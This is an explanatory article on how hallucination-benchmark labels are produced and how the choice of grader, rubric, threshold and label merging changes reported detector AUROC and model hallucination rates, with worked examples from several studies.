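# Where hallucination benchmark labels come from, and how the choice of grader changes reported results

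## What hallucination labels, graders and detectors are

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement in a model's output that is false or has no basis in the material the model had to work from. A detector scores how likely an answer, a claim or a single token is to be hallucinated. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of answers, each labelled as hallucinated or correct. A person or a program assigns these labels, and two careful labellers following different rules can give the same answer opposite labels.

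*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. Asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a small open-weight model replied that it flows through Melbourne, and added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference answer, the short correct answer stored with the benchmark question, is "Melbourne". Two human annotators labelled the reply correct, but GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers also used as a labeller, labelled it a hallucination. The researchers had told GPT-5-mini to ignore outside knowledge and to count a claim as hallucinated if the reference answer contradicts it or doesn't support it. "Melbourne" alone doesn't support the claim about Victoria, so GPT-5-mini's label followed the rule. When the researchers cut the reply down to its core answer, GPT-5-mini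 labelled it correct under the same rule.

The annotators followed a different rule, which did not penalise an answer for including a true detail that the reference omits. Such disagreements were common. Of 138 answers that both annotators had marked correct, GPT-5-mini labelled 73 as hallucinated.

A rubric is a written rule for labelling, and a grader is the person, formula or language model that applies it. A language model used as a grader is called a model judge.

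### Two senses of hallucination

The word "hallucination" has two senses. In one, a model hallucinates when its output contradicts a source it was given, such as a report it is summarising or documents that a search step retrieved. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls this an intrinsic hallucination. In the other sense, a model hallucinates when it states something untrue, whatever documents it had.

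An answer can easily be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when its context contains the sentence "Google was founded in 2001". The answer is factually correct but contradicts the context. If the model had repeated 2001, its answer would have matched the context but been factually wrong. A benchmark's designers therefore have to choose one sense before anyone can label either answer.

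The Yarra answer is odder, because it is not a hallucination in either sense. Nothing in the reference contradicts the detail about Victoria, and the detail is true. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, allow a statement three relations to the available evidence: the evidence can support it, contradict it or leave it undetermined. The detail about Victoria is undetermined by the word "Melbourne". It becomes a hallucination only under a stricter version of the source sense, in which everything in the answer must have support in the reference. That criterion is reference faithfulness. The annotators applied factual correctness, which requires only that an answer contain no false specific claim. (Both have formal definitions, which matter once a benchmark has to choose between them.)

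Papers on hallucination define the same terms differently, and "extrinsic" causes the most confusion. In the survey, it describes added content that nobody can verify against the source. In the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025), it describes content inconsistent with the model's training data, so an answer that matches the training data but has since become false is not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the *HalluLens* definition and notes that popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which supply no documents, do not clearly test for hallucination in this sense, because nobody has generally established that a model's training data contain all the answers.

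*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition must specify a reference world that settles what counts as true, the part of that world the model can access, and a policy for conflicts between sources. In summarisation, the reference world is the document, the model can access all of it, and the document overrides other sources. GPT-5-mini and the annotators disagreed in the Yarra case because they used different reference worlds. GPT-5-mini's was a single word, while the annotators could consult Wikipedia and the open web.

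### The four parts of a detection result

A typical claim in this field has the form "method M reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA". That number depends on four things, only two of which appear in the claim.

The first is the model that wrote the answers. TriviaQA holds questions and reference answers, so researchers have to run a model on the questions before they have any hallucinations to detect. The choice of model affects the hallucination rate. Valjakka and colleagues put the same 300 questions to three models, and their main annotator found hallucinations in 38.0% of Gemma-2-9B's answers, 44.7% of Llama-3-8B's and 51.0% of Mistral-7B's.

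Belikova and Rykov sort hallucination detectors by the access to the model they need. Some work on text alone. They either sample several answers to one question and measure how far the answers disagree, or prompt a language model for a verdict. Others need data from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to its own words. This second group includes probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property, here hallucination, from a model's internal activations.

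The grader assigns the label. In question answering, it usually compares the answer with a reference answer, using either a word-overlap formula or a model judge. The detectors in the studies that Valjakka and colleagues surveyed do not take the reference answer as input, so it affects their results only through the labels. The metric then combines the detector's scores and the labels into one number.

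These parts overlap in two ways that cause confusion. A language model can serve as the detector or the grader, and a model that does both tends to make the same mistakes in each role, which makes the detector look more accurate than it is. Developers also need labelled answers both to train a probe and to test it, and a probe trained on one grader's labels learns to predict how that grader would label an answer.

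### The metrics

Throughout, "positive" means hallucinated. Suppose a detector has scored five answers (the numbers are invented) and a grader has labelled them:

| Answer | Detector score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | hallucinated |
| B | 0.7 | correct |
| C | 0.6 | hallucinated |
| D | 0.4 | correct |
| E | 0.2 | correct |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. With s⁺ for the score of a positive item and s⁻ for that of a negative one,

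AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻).

The table has two positives and three negatives, which make six positive-negative pairs. Answer A outscores all three negatives. Answer C outscores D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

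Someone who wants to use the detector has to pick a threshold, and the remaining quantities depend on it. Say the detector flags everything above 0.5, which means A, B and C. A and C are true positives (TP). B is a false positive (FP), a correct item that the detector calls hallucinated. There are no false negatives (FN), which would be hallucinated items that slip through, and D and E are true negatives (TN). Then:

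- Precision, the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, is TP/(TP + FP) = 2/3.
- Recall, the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags, is TP/(TP + FN) = 2/2 = 1.
- The false-positive rate, the share of correct items that the detector flags, is FP/(FP + TN) = 1/3.
- Prevalence, the share of all items that are hallucinated, is (TP + FN)/(all items) = 2/5.

A detector's precision depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.89 if half the answers are hallucinated, but 0.30 if one in twenty is. AUROC does not change with this share, provided that the score distributions for hallucinated and correct answers each stay the same.

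Cohen's κ (kappa) belongs to an earlier step, when researchers check one labeller against another. It is the agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "hallucinated" labels but handed the labels out at random. Take 100 invented answers. A person labels 40 of them hallucinated and a model judge labels 50. Both say "hallucinated" for 35 and both say "correct" for 45, so pₒ = 0.80. Chance would give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. So κ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, a good deal less impressive than "80% agreement". The two annotators of Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 271 of the 300 answers that both had labelled, or 90.3%, which came to a κ of 0.808. κ has limits as a summary, one being that it does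 not show which labeller says "hallucinated" more often.

### Labels have errors of their own

The AUROC calculation used answer B's label and did not check whether B was true. Belikova and Rykov express a detector's score on a benchmark as the average, over the benchmark's items, of a metric that compares the detector's output with the label. They conclude that the score describes the detector and benchmark as a pair. Ground truth, meaning whether the claim is in fact true, enters the formula only through the label that stands in for it.

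In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) make the same point by writing AUROC twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels a grader produced. Only the second can be computed, so a detector's result measures its agreement with a labelling process that makes errors. Like a detector, a grader has a recall and a false-positive rate, which researchers usually measure against human labels.

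Valjakka and colleagues gave the faithfulness rule from the Yarra example to GPT-5.4, a more capable OpenAI model, and had it label the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. The human annotator had found 147 of them correct. GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of those 147 hallucinated, and missed none of the real hallucinations. A detector tested on these labels would face 297 positives and three negatives, so every pair in the AUROC would include one of the same three answers. The score would be almost useless as a measure of the detector's ability to find false statements. When given a factual-correctness rule instead, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 of the 147 correct answers and missed 17 hallucinations. It made far fewer errors than before, but still mislabelled nearly one answer in five.

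Human labels are better but still imperfect. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers they both labeled, and the main results use the first annotator's labels, with no further review to settle the disagreements.

### Measuring a detector and measuring a model

Labels serve a second purpose, which readers often confuse with the first. They are used to calculate a hallucination rate, the share of a model's answers that the grader labels as hallucinated. This rate measures the model that wrote the answers and doesn't involve a detector, whereas AUROC measures the detector. Changing the grader affects both numbers, in different ways.

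For the rate, all that matters is how many labels are wrong in each direction. If h is the model's true hallucination rate, r the grader's recall and f its false-positive rate, the grader will on average report

observed rate = r·h + f·(1 − h).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for accuracy and illustrates it with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. For hallucinations, this means r is 0.7 and f is 0.1. A model that hallucinates 5% of the time would then have a measured rate of 13%, and one that hallucinates 50% of the time would have a measured rate of 40%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 25%, so it overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

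Solving the formula for h gives h = (observed rate − f)/(r − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence under measurement error. The correction requires estimates of r and f from a sample that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so the correction recovers the rate that people would have reported.

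AUROC also depends on which answers the grader gets wrong. In the example of the five invented answers, the detector's scores stay the same whichever grader is used. If a second, stricter grader also calls B hallucinated, the hallucination rate rises from 40% to 60%. The positives are now A, B and C, which all outscore D and E, so the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1. If the stricter grader leaves B alone and calls E hallucinated instead, the rate is still 60%, but the AUROC falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

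A grader can also get the hallucination rate right while mislabelling many answers. GPT-5-nano, a smaller OpenAI judge, graded the Llama-3-8B answers using a long factual-correctness prompt and arrived at exactly the human annotator's hallucination rate. It had mislabelled 24 correct answers as hallucinated and 24 hallucinated answers as correct, so the errors cancelled out. The labels were good enough for measuring Llama-3-8B's overall rate, but anyone using them to test a detector would have had 48 wrong labels out of 300 and would have needed to know how those errors were related to the detector's scores.

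Santilli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of grader error. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the detector's scores, the AUROC moves toward 0.5, but no detector gains an unfair advantage over another. (They call this estimate "unbiased", which is true of the comparison between detectors but not of the AUROC value itself.) If the mistakes and the scores both depend on a third factor, such as answer length, the labels favour some detectors over others. When they scored eight uncertainty-based detectors against seven automatic graders, both the AUROC values and the ranking of the detectors changed with the grader.

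## Tracing each label to its source

Label provenance is the full record of how a label came about, including who or what assigned it and any later changes. Papers tend to spread this record over a methods section, an appendix and a code repository, so a reader has to piece it together. It helps to do so in a fixed order: who wrote the answers, how the researchers selected them, what unit the grader judged, what evidence it saw, what rule it applied, how the researchers combined several votes, and how they turned any intermediate classes into a yes or no.

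Three kinds of hallucination label are common. The first comes from a formula that scores how similar an answer is to a reference answer, with a cut-off that determines the label. The second comes from a model judge that sees both the answer and the reference. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) used such a judge to train and test a detector, also called CHORD, that reads a model's internal activations and has to work on model families absent from its training data. The third comes from people who check a text against a supplied document, as annotators did for 750 model-written summaries in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

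| Step | Similarity cut-off | Model judge (CHORD) | Human annotation (FaithBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the answers | the models under study | eight open-weight models | ten models |
| Selection | a question set, or a sample of it | up to 10,000 random items per question set | passages whose summaries split the detectors |
| Unit | whole answer | whole answer | spans, pooled into one label per summary |
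| Evidence | reference answer | accepted answers; sometimes context or known wrong answers | source passage, plus world knowledge for some classes |
| Rule | similarity above the cut-off | a prompt for GPT-4o | a scheme of four classes |
| Votes | none | one judge | two or three annotators |
| Reduction to two classes | the cut-off itself | abstentions join the correct answers | "benign" joins correct, "questionable" joins hallucinated |

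### Who wrote the answers

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by how the errors got into them. Natural benchmarks contain what models wrote during ordinary tasks. Semi-natural benchmarks also contain genuine model errors, but their designers set up conditions that produce more of them. PsiloQA, for instance, withholds the context a model needs to answer. Synthetic benchmarks contain deliberately created errors. A detector can do well on synthetic errors by picking up traces of how they were made, and may then fail on natural ones.

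Readers cannot tell from a dataset's name where a paper's labels came from. HaluEval comes with hallucinated answers, which makes it synthetic. Deng and colleagues used its questions, passages and reference information but had their eight models write new answers. They gave HaluEval's wrong answers to the judge only as examples of what to reject. Two papers can therefore both report an AUROC "on HaluEval" without sharing any answers or labels.

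Generation settings, such as the limit on answer length, also affect how many labels are wrong. Valjakka and colleagues capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens, depending on the model, and 258 of their 900 answers hit the cap and broke off mid-text. Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's agreement with the main annotator was κ = 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on truncated ones. Agreement also fell with length among complete answers, so the cause may be length rather than truncation itself.

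### Which answers stayed in

FaithBench shows how much selection can affect a benchmark. Bao and colleagues started with many models' summaries of the same passages, taken from a public hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara. They ran five popular detectors over the summaries from ten models and kept 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing noisy and overly specialised passages, they had 75 left. They reasoned that detectors already catch the obvious hallucinations, so human effort should go to the hard cases.

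This is a sensible use of annotators' time, but it limits the detectors' average accuracy. When five detectors give yes-or-no verdicts and do not all agree, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries cannot exceed 80%. The best balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 62.3%, and 14 of the 20 detector set-ups scored below 57%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hallucinated summaries and the accuracy on acceptable ones, so guessing scores 50%. These figures describe performance on disputed summaries, and detectors may do better on ordinary ones. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of detectors and models may not hold for all samples.

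The results don't clearly show that the filter disadvantaged the five detectors it used more than others. AlignScore, which was not part of the filter, did about as badly as the weaker of those five.

The benchmark's version also belongs in the record. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) first released *FaithBench* with 660 summaries, and the final version has 750. GPT-4-Turbo, prompted as a judge, scored 57.7% on the first version and GPT-4o scored 56.3%. On the final version, they scored 56.0% and 56.2%. The MiniCheck detector built on Roberta dropped from 55.0% to 52.0%, while the one built on Deberta stayed at about 55%. Gaps of a point or two on this benchmark are too small to rank detectors by.

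Items can also drop out after labelling. Deng and colleagues kept only the answers for which the judge returned a verdict their software could parse. If parsing failed mostly on long or strange answers, the remaining set would be easier than the original.

### What unit the grader judged

A grader can judge a whole answer, a single claim, or a span of text as short as one token. This choice affects the hallucination rate even when graders agree on every fact. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The claim-level rate is then 5%. If one false claim is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, the answer-level rate for ten-claim answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

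Claim-level scores also involve a hidden step, splitting the answer into claims. The denominator depends on how finely the answer is split and which statements are discarded as uncheckable. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the splitting as part of the measurement and advise against comparing claim-level results based on different ways of splitting.

Annotators who mark error spans can disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the reply "Paris, founded in 1887", the date is wrong, but one annotator might mark "1887" and another "founded in 1887". A detector that flags "1887" matches the first annotator but scores 0 against the second on exact-span F1, which requires identical boundaries. It scores 0.42 against the second on character F1, which measures overlap, because its precision is 1 and its recall is 4/15.

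Belikova and Rykov propose a metric, Span Coverage F1, under which the same prediction scores 1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted spans that lie wholly inside an annotated span and the share of annotated spans that contain at least one predicted span. The metric does not penalize a detector for being more specific than the annotator, but it is far too lenient if used alone. When they predicted a single character inside every annotated span, the score was perfect even though the predictions covered only 3.1% of the annotated text on average. They also show that one prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 as the annotation goes from characters to words, entities and sentences, each with its customary metric.

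When a detector's output and a benchmark's labels have different units, someone has to convert one into the other. Belikova and Rykov's formal framework includes this conversion in the score, along with any threshold or pooling rule. Span verdicts can be pooled into a verdict on the whole answer, but there is no way to tell from that verdict alone which span was wrong. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label of any span in it, so one doubtful phrase can determine the label of a long summary.

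### What evidence the grader saw

FaithBench uses the source passage as its evidence, even where the passage is factually wrong. Deng and colleagues gave their judge the question, a list of accepted answers and the model's answer, together with a context passage and a list of known wrong answers where the dataset had them. Only two of their seven datasets, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, have a list of wrong answers, so the judge had more information on some datasets than on others. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, they ran the generated code against tests where they could and otherwise had the evaluator decide from the reference code and the tests, so labels on that dataset could come from two different graders.

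Some graders label answers without outside evidence. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label answers to the long-form question set LongFact from the model's own knowledge, with no reference answer or search. The same judge had agreed with human annotators on 95.3% of a TruthfulQA sample, but the paper cautions that this figure does not establish the accuracy of the LongFact labels. That caution is justified because a judge cannot reliably detect errors about facts missing from its own knowledge. A search-based grader avoids this problem by looking up outside evidence before labelling a claim.

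The evidence behind human labels is often harder to reconstruct. Valjakka and colleagues did not log how often their annotators consulted sources other than the reference answer.

### What rule the grader applied

The labeling rule is easiest to find when it is numerical. ROUGE-L, the formula behind many reference-based labels, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer counts as correct if its score clears a cut-off.

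Valjakka and colleagues collected the cut-offs used in well-known detector papers and found that they differ. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) use ROUGE-L above 0.3. Yin and colleagues (2024) use ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 in their main experiments and at least 0.3 as a check. Chen and colleagues (2024) report two separate measures, ROUGE-L above 0.5 and cosine similarity above 0.9. Cosine similarity here measures how close two texts are after a model has turned each into a vector. Duan and colleagues (2024) use a cut-off of 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or the similarity of sentence embeddings.

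These differences can decide a label. If the reference is the single word "Melbourne" and an answer of n words contains it, ROUGE-L comes to 2/(n + 1). Some invented answers to the Yarra question show what follows:

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Above 0.3 | At least 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 1.00 | correct | correct | correct |
| Melbourne in Victoria | 0.50 | correct | correct | hallucinated |
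| It flows through Melbourne | 0.40 | correct | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| The River Yarra flows through Melbourne | 0.29 | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Sydney | 0.00 | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Only the last answer is false. With a one-word reference, the cut-off effectively limits an answer's length to five words at 0.3 and two or three at 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues found that the cut-offs that best reproduced their main annotator's labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below any in the papers they surveyed. The best cut-off was lowest for Mistral-7B, whose answers were longer, so a single cut-off affects models differently.

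A model judge uses a prompt instead of the number, and a short description of the prompt can leave out a lot. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), whose detector measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, also used two kinds of label. For sentence-length answers, they asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the expected one. For biographies, GPT-4 split the text into claims and the researchers labelled each claim by hand.

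Deng and colleagues define hallucination in three slightly different ways. When they set up the problem, they call an answer hallucinated if it commits to something that does not align with the reference. Their formal statement of the detector's task is looser and allows any answer that does not contradict the reference. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is correct if it matches an accepted answer, and a hallucination if it matches a known wrong answer, contradicts the accepted ones, or introduces fabricated content that they do not support. The reply that named Melbourne and added a true detail about Victoria is acceptable under the first two definitions. Under the third, it could go either way, depending on whether GPT-4o classifies an unsupported detail as fabricated.

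*CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination detection across languages and domains, is more explicit about partly correct answers. Its prompt instructs the judge to label them hallucinated if they contain a clear factual error.

### How several votes became one

Someone who has labels from several annotators can take the majority or, like Bao and colleagues, the most severe label that anyone gave. Imagine three annotators who work independently, each of whom wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries and misses 20% of hallucinated ones. Taking the most severe label flags 14% of the sound summaries and misses under 1% of the hallucinated ones. A majority vote flags 0.7% and misses 10%. (FaithBench's annotators discussed their disagreements in a second round, so their errors were not independent and these figures do not carry over.)

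With spans, changing the reference can move two metrics in opposite directions. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English answers from the Mu-SHROOM benchmark, each marked by about eleven people. They treated one person's marks as a detector's predictions and scored them against everyone else's. For the same predictions, changing the reference from text marked by a majority to text marked by anyone lowered exact-span F1 from 0.288 to 0.071 and raised Span Coverage F1 from 0.410 to 0.750.

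A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024) describes a detector entered in a shared task whose labels came from majority votes among five annotators. The detector matched the majority label on 81.4% of 499 items. It matched on only 62.1% of the 145 items where the annotators split three to two, which implies about 89% on the rest. For some of the detector's apparent errors, then, two of the five annotators had chosen the same label as the detector.

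A different problem arises when the models being evaluated help decide the labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined items on which the dataset label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. Two people judged each item separately and then discussed it. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority vote of five: their two labels, the original label and the two models' predictions. The two people's votes then cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed with each other, their answer became the label.

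Later corrections can also be biased in one direction. The labelling protocol in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* re-checks only the answers that the judge first called hallucinated, so it can correct false alarms but not missed hallucinations. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, the authors labelled 138 responses by hand without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. After this review, the human and judge labels agreed on 94% of the responses. The authors did not re-examine the agreements in the same way, so any errors they shared with the judge remained, and the 94% is probably higher than the agreement before the review. The human labels replaced the judge's in the reported results, which therefore mix human and judge labels.

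### How several classes became two

FaithBench has four classes. "Consistent" text agrees with the passage, and "unwanted" text is a clear hallucination with nothing to redeem it. "Benign" text is also clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. "Questionable" text is a case on which people may reasonably differ. Each model has 75 summaries, and its hallucination rate and rank depend on which classes count:

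| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% (joint 3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 64.0% (5th) | 69.3% (4th) |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh because 16 of its 75 summaries contain a benign addition and nothing worse. Such additions are a serious fault for readers who want summaries confined to the source, but they hardly matter to readers who only want to avoid being misled.

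To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the other two classes as acceptable. Flagging a benign addition therefore counts as a false positive, even though the annotators agreed that the passage did not support it. Several of the tested detectors check specifically whether the passage supports the summary.

In CHORD, the class that disappears is abstention. The judge sorts answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, the last being for a model that admits it does not know. Deng and colleagues then merge abstentions with correct answers. (They code this merged class as 1, the reverse of the convention used here. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC alone but changes precision, recall and F1.)

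The merger is reasonable if the aim is to catch false claims, since "I don't know" makes none. But it alters what the AUROC measures. If a is the share of abstentions among the non-hallucinated answers, then

AUROC = (1 − a) · AUROC(hallucinated vs correct) + a · AUROC(hallucinated vs abstaining).

Suppose that two detectors are equally good at separating hallucinated from correct answers, each with an AUROC of 0.70, and that 30% of the non-hallucinated answers are abstentions. If one detector separates hallucinations from abstentions with an AUROC of 0.95, its overall AUROC is 0.775. If the other tends to mistake abstentions for hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.40, its overall AUROC is 0.61.

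This could matter for CHORD's headline result, an average AUROC of 0.804 against 0.715 for the strongest rival, InterrogateLLM. InterrogateLLM asks a model to reconstruct the question from the answer and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of hallucination. Nobody can reconstruct a question from "I don't know", so the method should score abstentions as suspicious, while the labels count them as correct. CHORD was trained on labels that count abstentions as correct. How much of the gap this explains depends on how often the models abstained. Training on the labels can't explain the gap by itself, because three other detectors trained on the same kind of labels averaged only about 0.5 on unseen model families. Deng and colleagues' description of the labelling protocol reports no check against human labels, which would have shown how reliably GPT-4o recognised abstentions.

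Keeping refusals as a third class avoids the problem. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) does this, and people who checked 120 answers under a three-way scheme agreed with the judge on 83.3% of them. With refusals labelled separately, a reader can calculate the AUROC with abstentions counted as correct, counted as errors or left out.

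## Deciding whether a label means unsupported or false

After choosing the unit and the evidence, a benchmark's designers must decide how to label a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Such a claim is a hallucination under reference faithfulness, but under factual correctness it is one only if it is false. On one set of 300 answers, switching from the first rule to the second lowered the hallucination rate reported by a model judge from 81% to 47%.

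### The two criteria as formulas

Valjakka and colleagues define both criteria over the claims in an answer. Let a be the answer, R the reference answers stored with the question, and c a single claim in a. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. A label of 1 means hallucinated, and each label is 0 unless its condition holds:

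y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is verifiable and not true

A verifiable claim states something specific, such as a name, a date or a place. A claim counts as true if a person following the annotation protocol judges it correct, so factual correctness here depends on a labelling procedure.

Four possible answers to the question about the River Yarra, whose reference answer is "Melbourne", show where the criteria part (the middle two are invented):

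| Answer | Type | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | correct core alone | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | correct core, false detail | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | wrong core | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | correct core, true detail missing from the reference | 1 | 0 |

"Sydney" contradicts the reference, which is enough for a 1 under either formula. The reference doesn't mention Tasmania or Victoria, so both details are unsupported and y_faith is 1 for both answers. y_fact also depends on whether the detail is true. Only the detail about Tasmania is false, so of these two answers, only that one has a y_fact of 1.

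If the reference is correct, the two criteria can disagree in only one direction. Everything a correct reference supports is true, so an answer with a false claim must include something the reference doesn't support. Every answer with y_fact = 1 therefore also has y_faith = 1. A grader that applied faithfulness perfectly would produce no false negatives when checked against factual-correctness labels, and its false positives would be exactly the correct answers that add something true beyond the reference.

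This fails when the reference is wrong, because factual correctness as defined here assumes the reference is right about whatever it covers. An answer that repeats the reference's mistake is faithful but false. If the answer corrects the mistake, it still gets y_fact = 1, because contradicting the reference is enough for that label.

An answer that makes no claims gets 0 under both formulas. "I am not sure" is not a hallucination, however unhelpful it may be.

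### The test on 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues put 300 questions each to Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They took 100 from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 99 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Among the 900 answers, the main annotator found hallucinations in 72.3% of those to HotpotQA questions, but in only about 30% of those to questions from each of the other datasets.

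Seven model judges then labelled the same answers. Four were commercial models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7), and three were small open-weight ones (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each judge used two main prompts. The faithfulness prompt, p1, contains the rule that GPT-5-mini followed in the Yarra example. Under the correctness prompt, p2, a claim counts as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or the rest of the answer, or if it gives a specific detail that is false. This prompt states that a claim does not contradict the reference just by being absent from it, and has the judge answer a short series of yes-or-no questions.

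### One set of 300 answers worked through

The human annotator's rate of 44.7% for Llama-3-8B means 134 hallucinated answers and 166 correct ones. The two strongest judges in the study produced these labels for the same answers:

| Judge and prompt | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Labelled hallucinated | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 133 | 110 | 1 | 56 | 81.0% | 0.306 |
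| GPT-5.4, correctness | 121 | 20 | 13 | 146 | 47.0% | 0.779 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 118 | 27 | 16 | 139 | 48.3% | 0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness | 116 | 17 | 18 | 149 | 44.3% | 0.764 |

For GPT-5.4 under the faithfulness prompt, observed agreement is pₒ = (133 + 56)/300 = 0.630. The judge says "hallucinated" 81.0% of the time and the human 44.7%, so chance agreement is pₑ = 0.810 × 0.447 + 0.190 × 0.553 = 0.467. This gives

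κ = (0.630 − 0.467)/(1 − 0.467) = 0.306.

Under the correctness prompt, pₒ = (121 + 146)/300 = 0.890 and pₑ = 0.470 × 0.447 + 0.530 × 0.553 = 0.503, so

κ = (0.890 − 0.503)/(1 − 0.503) = 0.779.

Almost all the faithfulness errors are false positives, as the formulas predict. GPT-5.4 missed one hallucination, but of the 243 answers it called hallucinated, the human had found 110 (45%) correct.

The correctness prompt removed most of the false positives but raised the false negatives from 1 to 13, probably because it gives the judge a harder task. Under the faithfulness prompt, a judge can flag an invented founding date simply because the reference doesn't mention any date. Under the correctness prompt, the judge has to determine that the date is wrong, and these judges could use only what they had learned in training. The study tested seven judges on three sets of answers, and in all 21 pairings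 the change of prompt lowered the false positives and raised the false negatives. Agreement with the human improved in 19 of them.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the exception. Given the same faithfulness prompt as GPT-5.4, it flagged only 27 of the 166 correct answers, and its overall rate was within four points of the human's. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that a judge's capability doesn't determine how it interprets a criterion, but they don't identify what caused the difference.

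The human labels measure factual correctness, and nobody labelled these answers for faithfulness, so this evidence does not establish that Claude is the better judge. Claude may have agreed with the humans because it did not apply the written rule strictly. If a benchmark were meant to count unsupported claims, some of GPT-5.4's 110 "false positives" would be correct, and Claude's labels might be the less accurate ones.

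### Separating the criterion from the wording

The correctness prompt is longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so its better results might have come from clearer instructions rather than the change of criterion. To check, Valjakka and colleagues also wrote a structured version of the faithfulness rule and a terse version of the correctness rule. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers under each of the four prompts, in one run with the items interleaved.

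| Criterion | Form | False positives | False negatives | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | terse (p1) | 266 | 13 | 0.409 |
| Faithfulness | structured | 317 | 15 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | terse | 60 | 67 | 0.714 |
| Correctness | structured (p2) | 56 | 60 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised κ by 0.305 with terse prompts (95% interval 0.240 to 0.369) and by 0.434 with structured ones (0.371 to 0.494). Adding structure to the correctness prompt raised κ by only 0.025, with a 95% interval that extended down to zero. A third, more elaborate correctness prompt, tested separately, brought no consistent gain over p2.

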